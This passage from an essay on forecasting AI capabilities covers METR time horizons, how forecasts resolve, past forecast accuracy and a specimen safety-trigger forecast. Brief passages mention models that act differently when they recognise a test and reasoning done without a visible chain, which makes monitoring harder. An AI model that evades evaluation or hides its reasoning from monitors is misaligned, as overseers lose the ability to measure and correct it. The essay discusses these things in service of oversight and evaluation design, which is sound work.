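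A forecaster can use both results by separating the cases that the 1.5% combines. For example, the forecaster might think there is a one-in-three chance that a model that passes the test also gives novices substantial practical help. If the yearly risk stays at 0.3% without that help, it must be 3.9% with it to average 1.5%. Suppose the forecaster then halves the chance of substantial help to one in six because of the laboratory trial. The estimated risk falls to 0.9%, which is still three times the original 0.3%.

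Passing the virology test therefore didn't establish that models had crossed a biological threshold, but it gave developers a reason to add precautions and start measuring uplift directly. The specialists also thought precautions could work. Their median estimate of the risk fell back to 0.4% with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

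## Writing a forecast that can be checked in time

Even when a forecast uses a suitable unit, people may not be able to agree on whether it came true. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the best 50% time horizon that AI models would reach by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The longest horizon METR had measured by then was about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but recent progress looked faster, so she chose a higher median.

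By March, Cotra thought this was much too low. METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. Cotra, who now worked at METR, expected a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year "if we could measure this", but she doubted that her colleagues could create enough long tasks to measure it. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

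### One forecast, three sets of tasks

METR changed its tasks twice during the year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) came out on 29 January, two weeks after Cotra's first forecast, and the harder tasks followed in November. Whether her forecasts came true depends on the set:

| Task set | January forecast: median of 24 hours | March forecast: over 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | No answer, because METR's readings stop at models from November 2025 | No answer |
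| Time Horizon 1.1 | No answer, because readings above 16 hours are unreliable | No answer |
| New, harder tasks | Close: up to 27 hours by November | Too high so far, by a factor of almost four |

On the new tasks, the January forecast looks good. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the longest will be about 35 hours by 31 December, within the forecast's range of 15 to 40 hours. The March forecast looks wrong, although Cotra had more evidence when she made it.

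But in March Cotra was predicting results on tasks like METR's old ones. The new tasks may be harder for AI than old tasks that take people equally long. If a model with a 27-hour horizon on the new tasks would manage 100 hours on longer versions of the old ones, she was right. METR could investigate this by running weaker models, with horizons well below 16 hours, on both sets of tasks. How precisely a task is specified matters too. Cotra thought that in March agents could already do more than 100 hours' worth of certain very well-specified jobs, such as writing a C compiler.

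A clearer version of the January question would have been:

> What is the longest 50% time horizon, by point estimate, that METR will publish by 31 January 2027 for a model on public sale by 31 December 2026? The estimate must use METR's tasks and analysis code of 14 January 2026. If METR considers those tasks unreliable at that length, the answer will come from its next task set, after METR has converted the result using models tested on both sets. If this conversion is needed and METR hasn't published it by 31 January 2027, the question has no answer.

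The question has to specify the point estimate because the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so people could have placed the result on either side of 24 hours. The analysis code also matters because a correction as large as the 20% one in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) would lower the result from 27 hours to about 22, below Cotra's median.

Forecasters should also give a separate probability that the question will have no answer. In March, Cotra could have given one probability that the horizon would pass 100 hours and another that METR would be able to measure it. A decision-maker who saw a high chance of no answer could have paid for longer tasks in the spring.

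### What to fix in advance

Costa argues that a dated forecast is a claim about both a curve and the whole measurement system, including its versions and testing conditions. Whoever commissions the forecast therefore has to make several choices before anyone gives a probability.

A forecast question should first identify the version of the tasks, the scoring rules and the code that converts scores into the final measurement. It should also specify the agent software, the number of attempts and the spending limit.

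The forecaster also has to choose which models count. Outsiders can more easily check a question about public models, but a company that uses its models internally for months needs a forecast that includes those models. Someone must also have agreed to measure the models, or there may be no result to check. In May 2026, for example, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon.

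A forecast needs two dates, a cutoff for model releases and a later deadline for results. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, so a model released on 20 December would probably have no measurement by the end of the year. With only a year-end deadline, a forecaster who correctly expected a strong December release could be marked wrong.

A forecast that runs for a year or more needs interim readings on fixed dates, so that people can compare actual growth with the assumed doubling time. The gap between readings also affects the trigger level, because a model could pass the trigger the day after a reading and go unnoticed until the next one. With quarterly readings, a planner who needs nine months to prepare should therefore use 12 months in the lead-time formula.

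Finally, someone has to build a successor to the current test before it saturates. Whoever runs the tests should give both versions to the same models, then publish how to convert scores between them and the score at which they will switch to the new one. They should do this before testing any model whose result could settle the forecast. Otherwise, they could choose the conversion after seeing how each option would settle it.

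The successor may not use the same unit. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* thinks METR may be able to tell next year whether AI makes people ten times as productive, but not whether an AI's time horizon is over 200 hours. METR could replace timed human attempts with AI estimates of difficulty or with records of real work, but many of the new measures wouldn't be in human hours. Checking a forecast made in hours would then require converting it to a different unit, which usually adds more error than linking two versions of the same test.

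### How earlier forecasts did

In an early contest in 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. The best model had scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, predicting 57.1% against an actual 67.5%. They overestimated progress on a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures, predicting 70.4% against an actual 66.6%.

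Forecasters did better on a survey about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers with the results:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

The cyber forecast was the worst of the three, which matters because several safety thresholds concern cyberattacks.

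Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including some that he and others made for LEAP. This is a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The errors are easier to compare across units as time:

| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | When AI had reached it |
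|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | By the end of 2025, with 40% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% (Todd) | By the end of 2025, with 53% |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | By July 2026, with $100 billion |

The two benchmark forecasts were too slow by at least a year, the time-horizon forecast by about eight months, and the revenue forecast by at least five months. Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most, so the typical panel member was further off. Four questions answered by different people aren't enough to establish that revenue is the easiest unit to predict. Todd's own median revenue forecast, $225 billion for the leading developers by the end of 2026, may even turn out too high.

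Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that readers could have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months. The comparison with company leaders is rougher than the others because they mostly made public statements and didn't answer the panel's questions.

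He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also treated percentage points as equal steps, so he gave too little weight to small early gains such as a rise from 2% to 4%.

Experts can forecast badly even when the question hardly depends on a unit. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given only a 7% chance of this by December 2027. Such a question still needs a rule for when the problem counts as solved, because formal validation of the September result could take several years.

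*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, underestimated AI revenue but overestimated the pace of progress on other measures. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that its quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gave 58–66%, while counting each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

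### Separating errors about progress from errors in the unit

A forecast may miss because the forecaster misjudged AI or because the measurement changed. The simplest way to tell which is to take a model from the time of the forecast and retest it under the conditions used to resolve the question. If its score rises, the change in measurement accounts for that much of the miss.

The MATH contest allows a similar check. Google's Minerva scored 33.6% with one answer per problem, and 50.3% when Google generated many answers per problem and took the most common one. In log odds, the forecasters had expected a gain of 0.67 over the old record. The actual gain was 1.92 with single answers and 2.61 with voting. About a third of the forecasters' error therefore came from the extra computation, and the rest from a better model.

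The starting value can be wrong too. In a forecast for 2025, Cotra predicted that leading AI companies' annualised revenue would grow from $4.5 billion to $17 billion. It reached $30.5 billion, but the true starting figure may have been about $6.4 billion. At the growth rate she expected, revenue would then have reached $24 billion, so more than half of her error, on a logarithmic scale, would come from the starting figure. *AI 2027* had a similar problem and got a very low grade on uplift, mostly because its estimate of how much uplift AI was providing in April 2025 had since changed.

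Late corrections also change a forecaster's record. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result for 2025 as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. That doubled the median forecaster's error, from 6.3 points to 12.6.

Sometimes it's clear that a forecast was too slow, but not by how much. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* is about how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning, an ability that makes models harder to monitor. The researchers had predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra then saturated 10 of their benchmarks, scoring at least 98% on each, so their usual method gave an estimate of 2.5 hours with no upper limit. When they added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed Astra would fail them all, the estimate fell to 19 minutes. Leaving out the saturated benchmarks gave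 9 minutes. All three estimates are above 7 minutes, so the forecast was too slow, but it could have been wrong by a factor of 1.3 or of 20.

Acceleration forecasts are even harder to grade. In August 2026, the most aggressive forecast from Lifland and colleagues' model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. They now calculate a factor of 1.7 from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which would make the forecast a serious miss. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3, for which the same calculation would give about 1.2 for AI's part. Outsiders can't narrow the range because they haven't seen most of METR's evidence.

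### When nobody can check the forecast

Forecasters can detect late publication by comparing each model's release date with the date its reading appears. METR added Google's Gemini 3 Pro to its chart 11 weeks after the model's release, which was most of a doubling time. A contract with the measurer can set a deadline, and the forecast should state what happens if the measurer misses it. For a safety decision, the safest rule is to start preparing as if the reading had reached the trigger, because a developer would otherwise gain time by delaying the test.

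Unreleased models are probably a problem when a company's staff use a stronger model than its customers can buy, or when its releases jump well above the trend. The fix is to forecast internal models separately and have an outside evaluator test the strongest one on fixed dates. If the company wants to keep the score secret, the evaluator can publish only whether the score has passed the trigger.

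Redaction is a problem whenever outsiders can't recompute the conclusion. METR's chart of Anthropic's progress doesn't name the unreleased models. dprkay noticed that two of them share dates with public models and guessed that they were versions of those models. Each scores within two points of its public counterpart, a difference of less than about three weeks of progress. If the guess is right, the two unreleased models add little independent evidence about the trend. Before the assessment, the company and the evaluator should agree on the minimum they will publish, such as the result, its range and enough labelled data points for others to redraw the trend. A second evaluator could then check the confidential evidence.

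Dependence on one organisation can be measured too:

effective number of sources = 1 / (sum of each source's share squared)

Two sources that each supply half of the readings give a value of 2. Costa's audit, which relied heavily on METR, gives 1.85. More readings from METR would lower that value, however good they were. A decision-maker can instead fund a second group that uses different tasks, and decide in advance what to do if the two groups' results disagree. Epoch AI has tried different tasks on a small scale by testing models on its own work. Publishing the underlying data also helps. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the records needed to test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks.

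Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Evaluators can therefore look for signs of this in the models' written reasoning and question the developer using a standard checklist, as METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes for GPT-5.

### A specimen forecast

The forecast below is for an invented AI developer. Its safety policy requires stronger security and oversight before AI agents can do half of the company's 40-hour research tasks without help. Putting these in place takes nine months, including a month to test the model. The company measures agents' abilities only once a quarter, which can delay the start by up to three months, so it allows a lead time of 12 months. It plans for a fast doubling time of 3.6 months, at which the length of tasks agents can do would grow 10.1-fold over the lead time. It therefore divides 40 hours by 10.1 and sets the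 trigger for starting the work at about 4 hours.

The probabilities are based on a doubling time that is most likely around five months, with an 80% chance that it is between 3.6 and 7 months. They also account for readings typically being off by a factor of 1.3 and for a small chance of a sudden jump.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The chief executive starts the nine-month programme when a reading reaches the trigger |
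| Threshold | A 50% time horizon of 40 hours on the company's own research tasks |
| Instrument | Research Tasks 1.0: 120 private tasks that take an experienced employee between 30 minutes and 80 hours without AI. Tasks, marking rules and analysis code stay fixed from 1 January 2027 |
| Models | The strongest model that any employee can use on the reading date, released or not |
| Elicitation and budget | The company's best agent software, six attempts at each task and no human help. Each attempt may cost as much as the employee's time |
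| Measurer | An outside evaluator with access to internal models, who publishes the estimate and its interval within 31 days |
| Reading dates | The last day of March, June, September and December |
| Starting level | 2.5 hours on 31 December 2026 |
| Trigger level | 4 hours, by point estimate |
| Chance of reaching the trigger | 40% by the March 2027 reading, 85% by June and 95% by September |
| Chance of reaching the threshold | 5% by the December 2027 reading, 35% by June 2028 and 75% by December 2028 |
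| Successor | Research Tasks 2.0, with tasks of 4 to 320 hours, ready by 30 September 2027. The evaluator runs both sets on at least 30 models and saved checkpoints and publishes the link. It switches after the first reading above 20 hours and converts later results back to the 1.0 scale |
| Missing reading | The company starts preparing. The forecast for that date has no answer and doesn't count towards the forecaster's record |
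| Second measurer | Another group estimates every six months how much AI speeds up the company's progress. A central estimate of 1.5 or more also starts the programme |
| Scoring | The squared difference between each probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better |

Suppose the March reading is 4.3 hours. If ability doubles every five months, the threshold is 16 months away, and the company would have time to wait. It starts preparing anyway, because only 11.6 months would remain if ability doubled every 3.6 months, and the next reading is three months away. If readings later in the year suggest a doubling time closer to seven months, the company can spread the remaining work over a longer period.
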